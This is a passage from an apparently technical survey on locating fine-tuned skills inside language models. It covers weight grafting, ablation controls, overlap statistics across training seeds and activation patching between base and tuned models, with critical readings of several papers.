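Tests that keep a region and remove everything around it can also mislead when the few layers tested hardly affect the prediction. Removing nearly everything in those layers then changes almost nothing, so whatever remains looks sufficient.

Shilov and colleagues therefore check the layers themselves. Besides removing a group of neurons or keeping only the group, they empty the layers it occupies by removing all the feed-forward neurons, again sparing the few that are active on a large share of prompts. A group passes on a prompt only if the KL divergence is at least 0.7 after removing the group, at least 0.7 after emptying the layers, and at most 0.2 after keeping only the group. Emptying the layers is the same as keeping a group with no members, so it provides a floor, as the base model's score does for a graft.

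On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the median divergence was 3.15 with the layers emptied and 0.053 with only the six vowel neurons kept. The layers matter for these prompts, and the six neurons account for most of their effect on the prediction. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts.

Removing only the six vowel neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, more than emptying the layers did. Perhaps the six partly counteract other neurons in these layers, as N cancelled H in the earlier example. If so, removing them alone overstates their contribution.

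A group can also pass all three tests by luck. Across ten million varied prompts, the groups passed within at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, while a random baseline passed on 3%.

The same check is useful for weight changes. Suppose an experimenter undoes the fine-tuning changes in layers 5 to 8, except those in one region, and the model keeps its film-review skill. Before claiming that the region preserves the skill, the experimenter should revert all four layers completely. If the skill survives that too, the first result is not evidence for the claim.

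### Restoring a skill through activations it can do without

In one experiment in *When Skills Fail to Compose*, inserting activations and removing them seem to support opposite conclusions. Each skill is a block of 20 learned input vectors that makes a frozen model transform a string of digits, for instance by shifting 26647378 to 66473782. Nearly all the skills worked alone. When two blocks came before the same digits, the model was supposed to apply both skills in order, but it almost always failed, and in many cases the first skill's effect disappeared from the answer.

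The researchers tried to restore the lost skill by copying activations from a prompt where it worked. They replaced the whole residual stream in one layer at the digits, at the equals sign or at both. In the three smaller models, this raised accuracy on the combined task by at least 10 points in 19 of the 30 cases where the first skill had been lost. It failed in both cases from the largest model. In 18 of the 19 successes, copying from a prompt with the wrong first skill did clearly worse, so the recovery depended on which activations were copied.

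The researchers also tried to remove the first skill. They used simple classifiers to find the residual stream coordinates at the equals sign from which the skill was easiest to read, then replaced up to 256 of them with their means. The skill's accuracy did not change in any of the 32 cases.

Both results can hold because the two interventions are not opposites. The transplant replaced every coordinate, often at the digits, while the removal changed only some coordinates at the equals sign. After the removal, the model could still have used the remaining coordinates or the information at the digits. The coordinates most useful to a classifier also needn't be the ones that later layers use. And the transplant supplied something that a failing prompt lacked, while the removal took something away from a model that may have had several other ways to reach the answer, as in the earlier case where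 either A or B is enough.

The successful transplants are ambiguous. In 12 of the 19, the activations came from a prompt that already combined the first skill with an operation the model knew from pretraining. The answer to that source prompt determined the correct answer to the failing prompt. In one example, the source prompt's answer was the correct answer with every digit replaced by its complement. The copied activations may therefore have carried a nearly finished answer instead of the first skill alone. Only the other seven successes used a source prompt that contained just the first skill.

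Some attention heads showed the opposite pattern. They were necessary when a skill ran alone, but their outputs were not enough to restore it next to another skill. For three of nine trained skills in the smallest model, preventing four heads from reading the skill's input vectors reduced the skill's presence in the answers by 50 to 98 points. Doing the same to random sets of heads in the same layers rarely reduced it by more than 3 points. But copying these heads' outputs from a working prompt into a failing one raised accuracy on the combined task by at most 0.2 points.

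Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, found activations that had some causal influence on a classifier's verdicts but could be removed with little loss of accuracy. They ran texts through BERT, an older language model, and trained a linear classifier on 9,216 of its activations to tell whether a person or an AI system had written the text. They then selected between 53 and 92 of these activations as especially informative. Copying the selected activations from an AI-written text into a human-written one changed the verdict in only 1.1% to 8.2% of cases, depending on the AI system, but this was about 10 to 16 times as often as with random activations. Replacing the selected activations with their means lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 points for five of the six AI systems and by 1.06 points for the sixth.

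A classifier trained on only the 45 to 62 most consistently selected activations was 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for one trained on all 9,216. So a small set contains most of the information, but so do the thousands of activations outside it. Blicharz and Grunwald edited activations already extracted from BERT, so the removal could not affect any later layer, and redundancy in the activations is enough to explain the result.

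### Hidden necessity and false necessity

Later components can also compensate for a removed region, which can hide how much the intact model relies on it. Later layers receive a different residual stream after the removal, and some of them may add part of what is missing. The rescaling steps between layers can also amplify the remaining contributions when a large one is gone. Suppose a region normally adds 3 units of log-odds in favor of "great", and later layers add 2.5 units when they don't receive its contribution. Removing the region then lowers the log-odds by only 0.5 units, and accuracy may hardly change. To check for compensation, an experimenter can remove the region while holding all later components at their original activations, which measures only the region's direct contribution to the output. If the removal does much more damage with the later components held fixed, they were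 probably compensating.

Removal can make a component seem necessary when it isn't, by putting the model in a state it never encountered in training. For example, *When Skills Fail to Compose* prevented every later position from reading the second skill's input vectors, which might have been expected to free the first skill from interference. The first skill stayed lost in all 22 cases tested. But the digits kept their original position numbers, which left a gap of 20 positions between the first skill and its input. In a separate test with no second skill present, such a gap was enough to suppress 63 of 66 trained skills. Without that test, the failure could have been mistaken for evidence that the first skill needed the second skill's input vectors. Reverting weights carries a similar risk, because training never combined the base values inside the region with the fine-tuned values outside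 it. Comparing several kinds of removal helps, as does checking fluency. Mean replacement can still put the model in an unfamiliar state, because the combination of means may be one that no real text produces, even if each mean is ordinary.

### Planting information in known weights

These problems are hard to resolve without knowing where the skill is. If removing the region a method identifies has little effect, the method may have identified the wrong region, or the model may have a backup elsewhere. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this ambiguity by creating cases where the location was known. They trained only a small, chosen set of weights in a language model until it had memorized a new piece of information, then tested whether five localization methods could find those weights.

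They also built a second benchmark without a known answer. For text that a model had memorized during pretraining, they switched off the neurons that each method identified and measured how much of the text the model forgot. The methods ranked consistently on the two benchmarks, and those adapted from pruning, which shrinks networks by deleting unneeded parts, did well on both. The consistent ranking is encouraging for removal tests because it suggests that methods that do well at removal are also better at finding the right weights. But even the best methods identified neurons that weren't specific to a single memorized text.

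With planted information, the weight change is exactly zero outside the chosen region A. Grafting A into the base model reproduces the trained model, and reverting A reproduces the base model, so $R(A) = L(A) = 1$. For any region outside A, both shares are exactly zero. If a method selects weights outside A, the experimenter can count them as false alarms because training stored nothing there. An ordinary removal test doesn't allow this. Misses are harder to count, since training may have barely changed some of the weights in A, and overlooking those would not be a serious error.

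Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than finding a planted answer. Shilov and colleagues checked their neuron-scoring method against 28 neurons in one layer that other researchers had linked to addition. Their 40 highest-scoring neurons for addition included 17 of the 28, whereas 40 random neurons from that layer would include about 0.08 on average. Bair and colleagues found two heads that earlier work had linked to arithmetic. Chance can't explain either match, but two methods can agree and still miss the same backup components.

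Tests on planted information also have limits, because training confined to a few chosen weights may leave a simpler trace than ordinary fine-tuning, which can spread a skill over the whole model. Memorizing a text is also different from learning to classify film reviews. If a method fails on planted information, it probably shouldn't be trusted elsewhere, but success doesn't guarantee that it will work on a skill that training has spread widely.

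The same idea could provide a check for a test of double dissociation. An experimenter could train a model on film reviews while changing only region A, then on news topics while changing only a separate region B. Reverting B would return the model exactly to its state after the first round, which would keep the film-review skill and remove the gain from news training. The effect of reverting A would be less certain because the model learned to sort news with the changes in A already in place. Its news skill might depend on those changes, even though the second round changed only B.

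## Whether the same region appears in repeated runs

A region can pass the grafting and removal tests in one fine-tuned model and still be an accident of that training run. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. If training with a second seed puts the film-review skill in entirely different weights, the region found in the first model doesn't show where training on film reviews generally puts the skill.

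### What can recur and what can vary

The strictest requirement is that the same weights appear in every run. Comparing weight positions makes sense only because the runs start from the same base model. In two models pretrained separately, neuron 17 in one has no particular relation to neuron 17 in the other.

Two runs could also change different weights within the same attention heads or layers. Or they could move the activations in the same direction and change the same answers, even if they modify different components.

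Repeated runs may each produce a small sufficient region without producing the same one. Across the five data samples that Panigrahi and colleagues used for each task, graft accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points on SST-2 and 0.6 on QNLI. They also found small regions when they trained a new output layer instead of using a prompt. So small sufficient regions weren't limited to one sample or one way of reading out the answer, but these scores don't show whether the five regions for a task shared any weights.

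It also matters what differs between the runs.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a different region could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The localization search | The fine-tuned model | The search is noisy, or several regions of this model would do |
| The fine-tuning seed | Base model, data and optimizer | The location depends on chance events in training |
| The data sample | Base model and optimizer | The location depends on the particular examples |
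| The optimizer | Base model and data | The location depends on how training converts errors into weight changes |

### Overlap and its chance level

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights in both regions divided by the number in at least one:

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two regions of $k$ weights each share $m$ weights, their IoU is $m/(2k - m)$. Some papers instead report $m/k$, the share of one region that the other contains. Regions that share half their weights have an $m/k$ of 50% but an IoU of 33%, so we need to know which measure a paper uses to interpret its "overlap" figure.

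Two regions of $k$ weights, each chosen at random from a model with $N$ weights, share $k^2/N$ weights on average. For regions of 8,500 weights in a model with 85 million, that is 0.85 weights. Only about 0.2% of random pairs would share five or more weights, yet five weights are just 0.06% of a region. Even if two regions shared 850 weights, a thousand times the chance level, 90% of each region would be missing from the other.

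If the learned and Fisher regions in Panigrahi and colleagues' experiments were the same size, they shared roughly 1,400 weights. This is far more than expected by chance, but most of the weights in each region were not in the other.

A multiple of the chance level is also a poor way to compare regions of different sizes. If each region contains 20% of the model, chance alone gives an $m/k$ of 20%, and no overlap can exceed five times that. It is better to measure how far the overlap has moved from chance toward complete agreement:

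$$\frac{m/k - k/N}{1 - k/N}$$

This is 0 at the chance level and 1 for identical regions. For the regions of 8,500 weights that share 850, it is 0.10.

Random regions drawn from the whole model may set the chance level too low. Suppose 1% of the weights strongly affect the loss on almost any task, and the region found in every run lies within that 1%. Random regions within those 850,000 weights would share 85 weights on average, a hundred times the chance level for regions drawn from the whole model, even if none of the overlap were specific to film reviews. The overlap between regions for different tasks is therefore a useful comparison. If two film-review runs share 10% of their weights and a film-review run shares 9% with a news-topic run, then nearly all the overlap comes from something other than the skill.

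To compare two regions by component, one could list the ten attention heads that contain the most weights from each region and count the heads that appear on both lists. In a model with 144 heads, two random lists of ten share 0.7 heads on average, and only about one pair in 9,000 shares five or more. If the lists included every head with at least one weight from the region, any two regions would appear to use the same heads, because 8,500 scattered weights would probably touch nearly all of them.

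### Grafting across runs

Two regions could share few weights and still be interchangeable. To test this, the experimenter can take a region found in run A and graft the values that run B learned at the same positions. If $\gamma_A$ is the region from run A, and $\Delta_B$ and $P_{\text{ft},B}$ are the weight change and fine-tuned score from run B, the share of gain restored is

$$R_{A \to B} = \frac{P(\theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma_A \odot \Delta_B) - P_{\text{pre}}}{P_{\text{ft},B} - P_{\text{pre}}}$$

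Three other grafts from run B help interpret this number. Grafting run B's own region gives the best score one could expect. Grafting random positions, matched by matrix and size of change, gives a floor. Grafting positions found for another task shows whether the transfer is specific to the skill.

Suppose run B's own region restores 91% of the gain, the region from run A restores 60%, matched random positions restore 3%, and positions found for news topics restore 12%. Then the positions from run A restore about two-thirds as much of the gain as run B's own region, so most of the region's effect recurs at the same positions, even if the search in run B picked many different weights.

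This test also helps with the worry that a mask search can train a skill by choosing among weight changes. The search in run A had no access to run B's changes, so it could not have picked the ones that happened to be useful. If $\Delta_B$ were random noise, applying it at the positions in $\gamma_A$ would not tend to improve the score. This holds only if neither the search nor either training run used the test examples.

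A failed graft is harder to interpret. Run B might use other weights in the same heads, or its values at the positions in run A's region might depend on changes elsewhere in run B. Grafting whole components could separate these possibilities. The experimenter would copy all of run B's weights for the heads and neurons where run A's region is concentrated, then compare the result with that of grafting an equal number of random components.

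A stricter version combines the two runs in one model:

$$\theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma_A \odot \Delta_A + (1 - \gamma_A) \odot \Delta_B$$

The combined model is run B's fine-tuned model with run A's values inside the region. If it keeps the skill, run A's part can at least work alongside the rest of run B. But run B may not need its own fine-tuned values in that region, so the experimenter also has to revert the region in run B to its values before fine-tuning. If that destroys the skill and the combined model keeps it, run A's part can replace run B's.

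### The optimizer can decide whether a small region exists

Panigrahi and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning seed, so their results don't show whether another seed would produce the same region. But their small grafts failed after training with AdamW, which shows how much the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, can matter.

Their main experiments used stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With AdamW, a very common optimizer for language models, small grafts performed badly on both tasks they tested, SST-2 and QNLI, until they added this penalty to the training loss:

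$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + 0.001 \sum_j |\theta_j - \theta_{\text{pre},j}|$$

The two optimizers gave similar task performance when the researchers froze the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. So two models fine-tuned from the same base model can be about equally good at a task even though only one has a small region that is enough to perform it.

A likely reason is that SGD moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss, while AdamW divides each step by the typical recent size of that weight's slope. Under AdamW, weights with small slopes therefore move about as far as those with large ones. Suppose ten weights have a slope of 100 and ten thousand have a slope of 1. For a small step, each weight lowers the loss by roughly its slope times its movement. Under SGD, the ten steep weights contribute 10 × 100² = 100,000 units and the others contribute 10,000, so the ten provide 91%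 of the improvement. If all the weights move equally far, as they roughly do under AdamW, the ten contribute 1,000 units and the others 10,000, so the ten provide only 9%. This example covers a single step and ignores interactions between weights, but it shows how AdamW could spread the same skill over far more weights than SGD.

The penalty stops most of this spread because it discourages moving a weight unless the move lowers the task loss. But training with the penalty produces a different model. Finding a compact version of the skill there shows that training can produce one, but doesn't establish that the skill was compact in the ordinary AdamW model. Someone trying to localize a skill in a model already trained with AdamW therefore can't assume that a small sufficient region exists.

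### How often reinforcement learning changes the same weights

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) reports that runs with different seeds changed many of the same weights. The models were fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own outputs. Training typically changed only 5% to 30% of the weights, although it was free to change all of them, and the changed weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers. The sets of changed weights from two runs with different seeds overlapped by about 60%, compared with about 20% expected by chance. With different datasets or training algorithms, the overlap was 30% to 60%, compared with less than 15% expected by chance.

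These figures appear to be shares of one run's changed weights ($m/k$), not IoUs, because an IoU of 20% by chance would require each run to change a third of the model, which is more than Balashov reports. If so, an overlap of 60% corresponds to an IoU of 43% and is halfway between chance and complete agreement. That is substantial, but 40% of the weights that one run changed stayed the same in the other. If each run changed 20% of a model with seven billion weights, that would be 560 million weights.

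These figures may be unreliable because they come from a single researcher's preprint that contains basic errors, such as wrong full names for several standard training algorithms. More importantly, the paper's regions include every weight that changed by more than a small tolerance, whether or not the change affected any skill. The overlap therefore measures the extent to which training changed the same weights in different runs. The skill might depend on only a small part of the shared set, or mostly on changed weights that the runs don't share.

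Rounding could also produce some of the agreement. Computers often store weights in 16-bit formats, which have wider gaps between representable numbers for large weights than for small ones. A small update to a large weight can disappear when the computer rounds the result back to the old value. Both runs start from the same base weights, so they would tend to lose updates at the same positions even if training computed a nonzero update for every weight. The agreement expected by chance would be a fairer baseline if it were calculated among weights of similar size.

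Balashov also trained models while allowing only the previously changed weights to move. Over 99.9% of the final weights were almost identical to those from full training. Most would have matched anyway, because neither run changed them. But if 20% of the weights were free to move, at most 0.5% of those could have ended up noticeably different. This supports the claim that the other weights didn't need to change, but it doesn't show that a new run would change the same weights if all of them could move.

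### Different weight changes with the same effect

Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the opposite extreme in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*. They used LoRA to train Qwen3-Omni, an open model that takes in text, sound and video, to predict the brain activity of four people watching the TV series *Friends*. A linear readout turned the model's activations into predictions for 1,000 brain areas. They trained the same setup with 15 seeds and compared all 105 pairs of runs. The table shows how similar the runs' changes from the frozen base model were, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

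| What changed from the base model | Average agreement between seeds |
|---|---|
| Weights | 0.026 |
| Output of a single module | 0.151 |
| Activations after one layer | 0.355 |
| Activations after 16 layers | 0.595 |
| Activations at layer 32, which feed the readout | 0.860 |
| Predictions, using one shared readout | 0.934 |

The weight changes were almost perpendicular to each other but had nearly the same effect on the predictions. They weren't negligible, since the largest singular value of each change, which measures the most it can stretch an input vector, was 0.6 to 0.8 times that of the frozen matrix.

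But the low agreement between weights is mostly a consequence of LoRA. As Ying and colleagues point out, the update $BA$ lies in the space spanned by the rows of $A$, which start out random and change little in training. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the first step from $B = 0$ produces

$$\Delta W \approx -\eta\, G A^\top A$$

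If two runs have the same $G$ but different random matrices $A$, the expected cosine between their updates is about $r/k$, where $r$ is the rank and $k$ here is the number of columns. With $r$ = 16 and 768 columns, this is about 0.02, so the two runs would look almost unrelated in their weights even when training pushes both toward the same change.

The cosine of 0.026 therefore doesn't indicate how much full fine-tuning would vary between runs, since full fine-tuning doesn't restrict the update to a random set of directions. The cosine also doesn't measure how much the changed regions overlap. LoRA ordinarily changes almost every entry of a matrix, so the changed positions in two runs would have an IoU near 1, even though the changes themselves are nearly perpendicular.

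Ying and colleagues tested whether the agreement between activations from different seeds rises with depth simply because each layer adds independent noise that averages out. If so, agreement would have reached 0.82 to 0.87 by layer 8, but it was 0.43 to 0.54. The differences between seeds persisted through more layers than independent noise would, but they had mostly faded by layer 32.

They also attached one seed's readout to another seed's model, which is close to a graft across runs. This lowered the score, a correlation between predicted and measured brain activity, by 0.0012 with the original readouts and by 0.0024 with readouts refitted after training. The paper describes both losses as within the variation between seeds, although they exceed the 0.00077 it uses elsewhere as the smallest reliable difference. Both are small next to the 0.0356 gain from fine-tuning. A readout trained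 on one model worked almost as well on another model's activations, so the runs must have produced similar activation directions and not just similar predictions.

The correlation between two models' errors changed by only 0.00006 when the models shared 44% of their training data instead of 99%.

Predicting brain activity is quite different from a language skill such as classifying reviews, and every run used the same fixed base model and the same target measurements. More importantly for localization, the experiment compared the combined effect of changes in attention modules across 32 layers. A skill spread over all those modules could recur as reliably as one that depends on a few heads.

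### Rerunning the search on a fixed model

A localization method can give different answers even without any new training. The best-documented cases involve circuits, which are sets of components and connections that a method selects as responsible for a behavior. One such method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. According to *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that EAP-IG's circuits changed markedly when they paraphrased the prompts, and could vary substantially between runs even on the same data.

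To reduce this instability, Anani and colleagues run a search many times, deleting a random selection of the examples each time. They keep a component only if a large majority of the searches, usually over 95%, include it. If the searches neither include nor exclude a component consistently, the method makes no decision about it and leaves it out. In the image experiments, this guarantees with 99.9% confidence that adding, removing or replacing any one example would not change the decisions about the other components.

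They repeated the complete procedure 40 times for each of 100 image categories, using a fixed image classifier. The average IoU between repetitions was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the least stable categories. If the circuits contained about a third of the candidate components, as their most accurate circuits for these images did, chance would give an IoU of about 0.2.

This high agreement is not surprising, because each repetition combined 1,000 searches and so the frequency with which a component appeared could hardly vary. For a component that belongs in 95% of searches, the standard deviation of that frequency is only 0.7 percentage points. Anani and colleagues call the procedure "stable by construction". The agreement shows that they removed most of the sampling noise, but it doesn't show that a newly trained classifier would have the same circuit.

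A procedure can also consistently select the wrong region. Choosing the 8,500 weights that fine-tuning changed most would give the same region every time on one model, but this rule performed poorly in Panigrahi and colleagues' grafts.

Experiments with the small language model GPT-2 suggest that some of the instability comes from searches having to fill a fixed budget. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the name of the person receiving an object. Circuits from single EAP-IG searches needed 30% of the model's 32,491 candidate connections to reach 100% accuracy, while the combined searches reached it with 12.9%. A single search may first select a stable core and then fill the rest of its budget from many nearly equal candidates. Two searches could then have a low IoU even though both found everything the behavior needs. An experimenter could check this by grafting or keeping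 only the weights that both regions share.

How finely a method divides the model also affects stability. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a set of directions and describes each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. For one model with seven billion weights, they trained a 15-direction autoencoder five times, using different seeds. For every two runs, they paired the directions from one with those from the other and counted a pair as a match if the cosine between them exceeded 0.7.

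On average, 14 of the 15 directions (93.3%) matched, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.886. Venhoff and colleagues contrast this with the match rate of about 30% that Paulo and Belrose (2026) reported for large autoencoders. A description of a model in 15 broad directions can therefore recur when a much more detailed one doesn't. But this too was a rerun of the analysis on one model, so it doesn't show whether another round of reasoning training would produce the same directions.

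Reporting only the best run can hide variation between runs. In another part of the study, Venhoff and colleagues trained three sets of vectors for steering each base model toward the reasoning model's behavior and used only the set that did best on held-out problems. This is a reasonable way to build a working system, and they chose the set without using the final benchmarks. But we can't tell from the best of three sets how well a typical set would work.

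### What instability rules out

Even if the region for film reviews moves with every new seed, the skill may be localized within a single model. One fine-tuned model may depend on a particular small region while another model with the same skill depends on a different one. In the same way, two computers can store the same file at different disk addresses, and the file still has a definite location on each.

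If the region changes with the seed, that does refute broader claims, such as that fine-tuning on film reviews puts the skill in these 8,500 weights, or that the base model contains a special place for it. Changing the optimizer can even eliminate the small sufficient region, so whether a small region is sufficient does not depend on the skill alone.

Disagreement between searches on the same model is more damaging to a claim about that model. If the searches find two sufficient regions with no weights in common, neither should be called the location of the skill, even in that model. If the regions share some weights, those weights might be necessary, and the experimenter can test this by reverting them.

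Instability across runs may rule out only localization to individual weights, since the same heads, layers or activation directions may still recur. Ying and colleagues' results make this plausible, because nearly perpendicular weight changes led to similar activations, but they don't show that any small set of components recurs. Any reliable training method should produce similar behavior across runs, whether the skill is in three heads or spread over the whole model. If the test fails for weights, claiming that the skill is localized to components requires new evidence about components, such as overlap well above a matched chance level or a successful graft of the same components from another run.

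Finding the region in one released model is enough to remove the skill from that model, even if the region differs in other runs. But to predict where a future model will acquire the skill, the region has to recur across seeds and data, and probably across optimizers.

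## Tracing a skill through activations of the base and fine-tuned models

A skill may be easier to follow through a model's activations than through its weights, because very different weight changes can produce similar activations. Researchers run the base and fine-tuned models on the same text, copy the activations at one site from one model into the other, and see how the answer changes. The site could be the output of an attention head at one token, or a few directions in the residual stream. If some of the skill moves with the activations, the site mediates part of the effect of fine-tuning.

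### Mediation between two models

Let $P_{\text{ins}}$ be the score of the base model when the activations at the site come from the fine-tuned model. Let $P_{\text{rem}}$ be the score of the fine-tuned model when the activations at the site come from the base model. In both cases, the receiving model computes everything after the site with its own weights. Three differences describe the result:

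$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{ft}} - P_{\text{pre}}$$

$$\text{insertion effect} = P_{\text{ins}} - P_{\text{pre}}$$

$$\text{removal effect} = P_{\text{ft}} - P_{\text{rem}}$$

Dividing the insertion effect or the removal effect by the total effect gives the share of fine-tuning's effect that the site mediates. The two shares can be very different.

Suppose that on a positive review, the base model gives "great" a probability of 0.2 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.8, a total effect of 0.6. Inserting the fine-tuned model's activations at one head into the base model raises its probability to 0.5, an insertion effect of 0.3. Inserting the base model's activations at that head into the fine-tuned model lowers its probability to 0.7, a removal effect of 0.1. So the head mediates half of the total effect when measured by insertion, but only a sixth when measured by removal.

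The likely explanation is redundancy. In the removal experiment, everything except the head's output still comes from the fine-tuned model, and this raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.7, which is five-sixths of the total effect. The head can supply half of the effect and the other routes can supply five-sixths, so a third of the effect is available from either. The mismatch doesn't come from measuring probabilities, because the result is similar in log-odds, where adding the head's output produces 50% of the effect and removing it loses only 19%.

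Removal can also have a larger effect than insertion. If insertion had raised the probability only to 0.25 and removal had lowered it to 0.3, the shares would be 8% for insertion and 83% for removal. The head's new output would then have little effect in the base model, perhaps because only the fine-tuned model's later layers can use it.

These are the same patterns as for grafting and reverting weights, and the same identity holds. The share lost by removal is one minus the share that all the other routes supply without the site. But a site's activations can differ between the models because of weight changes anywhere before it, so a site can mediate the skill even if fine-tuning changed none of its own weights.

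### Sites that mediate everything

Some sites have shares of 100% for every skill. Suppose an experimenter replaces the base model's whole residual stream after layer $\ell$, at every token, with the fine-tuned model's. Later layers have no other input, so this patch gives exactly the same output as grafting all the fine-tuned weights from the embedding matrix and the first $\ell$ layers into the base model.

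After the last layer, only the conversion into token scores remains. If fine-tuning didn't change that step, inserting the whole stream there reproduces the fine-tuned model's answers exactly, and removal reproduces the base model's. Both shares are therefore guaranteed to be 100% for any task, before the experiment is run. The same is true at a middle layer if fine-tuning changed only the layers before it.

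A result is informative only if part of the skill could have bypassed the site, so the site must be narrow, such as a few heads, a few tokens or a few directions in the residual stream. Patching the whole stream can still be useful when repeated at successive layers. If the share rises from 20% after layer 10 to 70% after layer 11, the changes in layer 11 add 50 percentage points when the earlier layers are fine-tuned and the later ones are not. But the full 70% reflects all the changes up to and including layer 11.

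### From two prompts to two models

Activation patching was originally a method for studying one model on two prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting the prompt. Causal tracing adds noise to the vectors for a name. The other method replaces the name, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in", and then tests which restored activations bring back "Paris".

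The choice between these methods had a large effect. In GPT-2 XL, adding noise gave a clear peak in the feed-forward blocks around layer 16, but replacing the name gave hardly any peak. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise put the model in states that don't normally occur, and they recommended replacing tokens.

They also recommended measuring the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right word minus its score for a wrong one, before the scores become probabilities. They normalized it as

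$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{original}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

This has the same form as the share mediated by insertion. One reason to prefer the logit difference to probability is that it can reveal components that push against the right answer. If "Paris" already has a probability near zero on the corrupted prompt, a component that makes "Paris" even less likely barely changes the probability, but it does change the logit difference.

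Patching between a base model and its fine-tuned version doesn't require corrupting anything, because running both models on the same text provides the two runs. The logit difference is still a sensible score when there are two candidate words, as in the film-review example, but it doesn't suit a skill such as always replying in German, which doesn't depend on one pair of words. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) instead lets the patched model write complete answers and counts how many show the behavior. It also compares the models' full next-token probabilities.

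Researchers also patch in both directions, following Heimersheim and Nanda's 2024 distinction between "denoising" and "noising". Denoising tests whether the inserted activations are enough to restore a behavior, and noising tests whether the behavior survives without them. When testing every site separately would take too long, researchers can now approximate the effects from gradients.

### Heads that fetch the answer

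Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, used patching between models to study why training on arithmetic improved an apparently unrelated skill, keeping track of objects in seven boxes. A prompt might list the apple in Box F and the computer in Box Q, then the contents of the other five boxes, and end with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B completed 66% of these prompts correctly. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B (trained with LoRA) and FLoat-7B (trained without it), both reached 82%.

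The researchers first identified 72 attention heads that were enough for Llama-7B to do the task when every other head's output was replaced with its mean. These heads work in sequence. Some collect information about the part of the text that first mentions the box, others use it to detect the object's position in the list, and a third group transmits that position to the final token. The last group, the "value fetchers", attends to the object at that position and copies it into the answer.

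With only the same 72 heads active, accuracy was 73% in Goat-7B and 72% in FLoat-7B. Prakash and colleagues report these as 89% and 88% of the full models' accuracy. But the same heads already reached 66% in Llama-7B, so their accuracy rose by only 7 and 6 points, or about 44% and 38% of the 16 points that the full models gained from fine-tuning. When the researchers searched for circuits separately in the two fine-tuned models, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72.

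To find which step had improved, they copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B on the same prompt. Inserting the value fetchers' outputs alone raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, so the share mediated by insertion was about 100%. Inserting the position transmitters' outputs also raised accuracy well above 66%.

These two shares add up to more than 100% because the groups are on the same route, not because they can substitute for each other. The transmitters' output determines where the fetchers read from, so the same improvement can pass through both groups and be counted in both shares.

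The result for the value fetchers is also partly a bottleneck effect. Their outputs contain the object that the model is about to name, so improvements in any earlier step would show up there too. The patch's success shows that Llama-7B's later layers can use the fine-tuned outputs, which wasn't guaranteed. But the result for the transmitters is more informative about what changed. These heads mainly carry a position rather than the object itself, so at least part of the improvement must already be present before the model fetches the answer.

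The paper describes this patching in only one direction. A removal test would show whether Goat-7B and FLoat-7B depend on the improved outputs or have other ways to reach the same accuracy.

### Swapping a whole layer

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) claims that the effect of training on human preferences is concentrated in a model's middle layers. The experiment compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 prompts, each with one answer that people preferred and one they rejected. The score was the log probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Replacing the base model's activations at one layer with the tuned model's raised this score most at the middle layers and had little effect at early and late ones.

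Each patch replaced the layer's whole hidden state, so the bottleneck objection applies. Replacing the whole state also makes the pattern across layers puzzling, because a patch near the last layer that covered every token should have reproduced almost all of the difference between the two models. Either the patches covered only some tokens, or the models differed little on this score and the middle-layer patches moved it far past the tuned model's score. Chaudhury doesn't report the total effect, which would help decide between these explanations.

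The size of the effect is another reason for caution. It averaged about 160 at layer 9. If that is in natural logarithms, the patch changed the odds between the answers by a factor of roughly 10⁷⁰. The activations recorded on a preferred answer also contain information about its words, so inserting them could make those words more likely even if tuning had no effect on preferences.

A second analysis provides similarly weak support. It used a regression to predict the patching effect from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, −0.18, so a larger distance there went with a smaller effect. Chaudhury also found that four directions reproduced nearly the full effect at layer 9, but reports their share of the variance as about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another.

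Patching in the other direction changed little, which Chaudhury interprets as a one-way flow of alignment information. If the patches covered the whole stream, which no route within the model bypasses, the tuned weights in the later layers must have been able to produce the preference from the base model's activations. This would explain the result more simply than a one-way flow.

Two controls, replacing activations with noise and copying the base model's own activations back into it, had almost no effect. But the copying changes nothing by design, and noise can make both answers less likely without changing the difference between them. A better control would insert the tuned model's activations from unrelated answers. The experiment may have found a real difference between middle and late layers, but the result is too uncertain to establish that alignment is localized, even in this one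 pair of models.

### A plausible subspace that carried almost none of the gain

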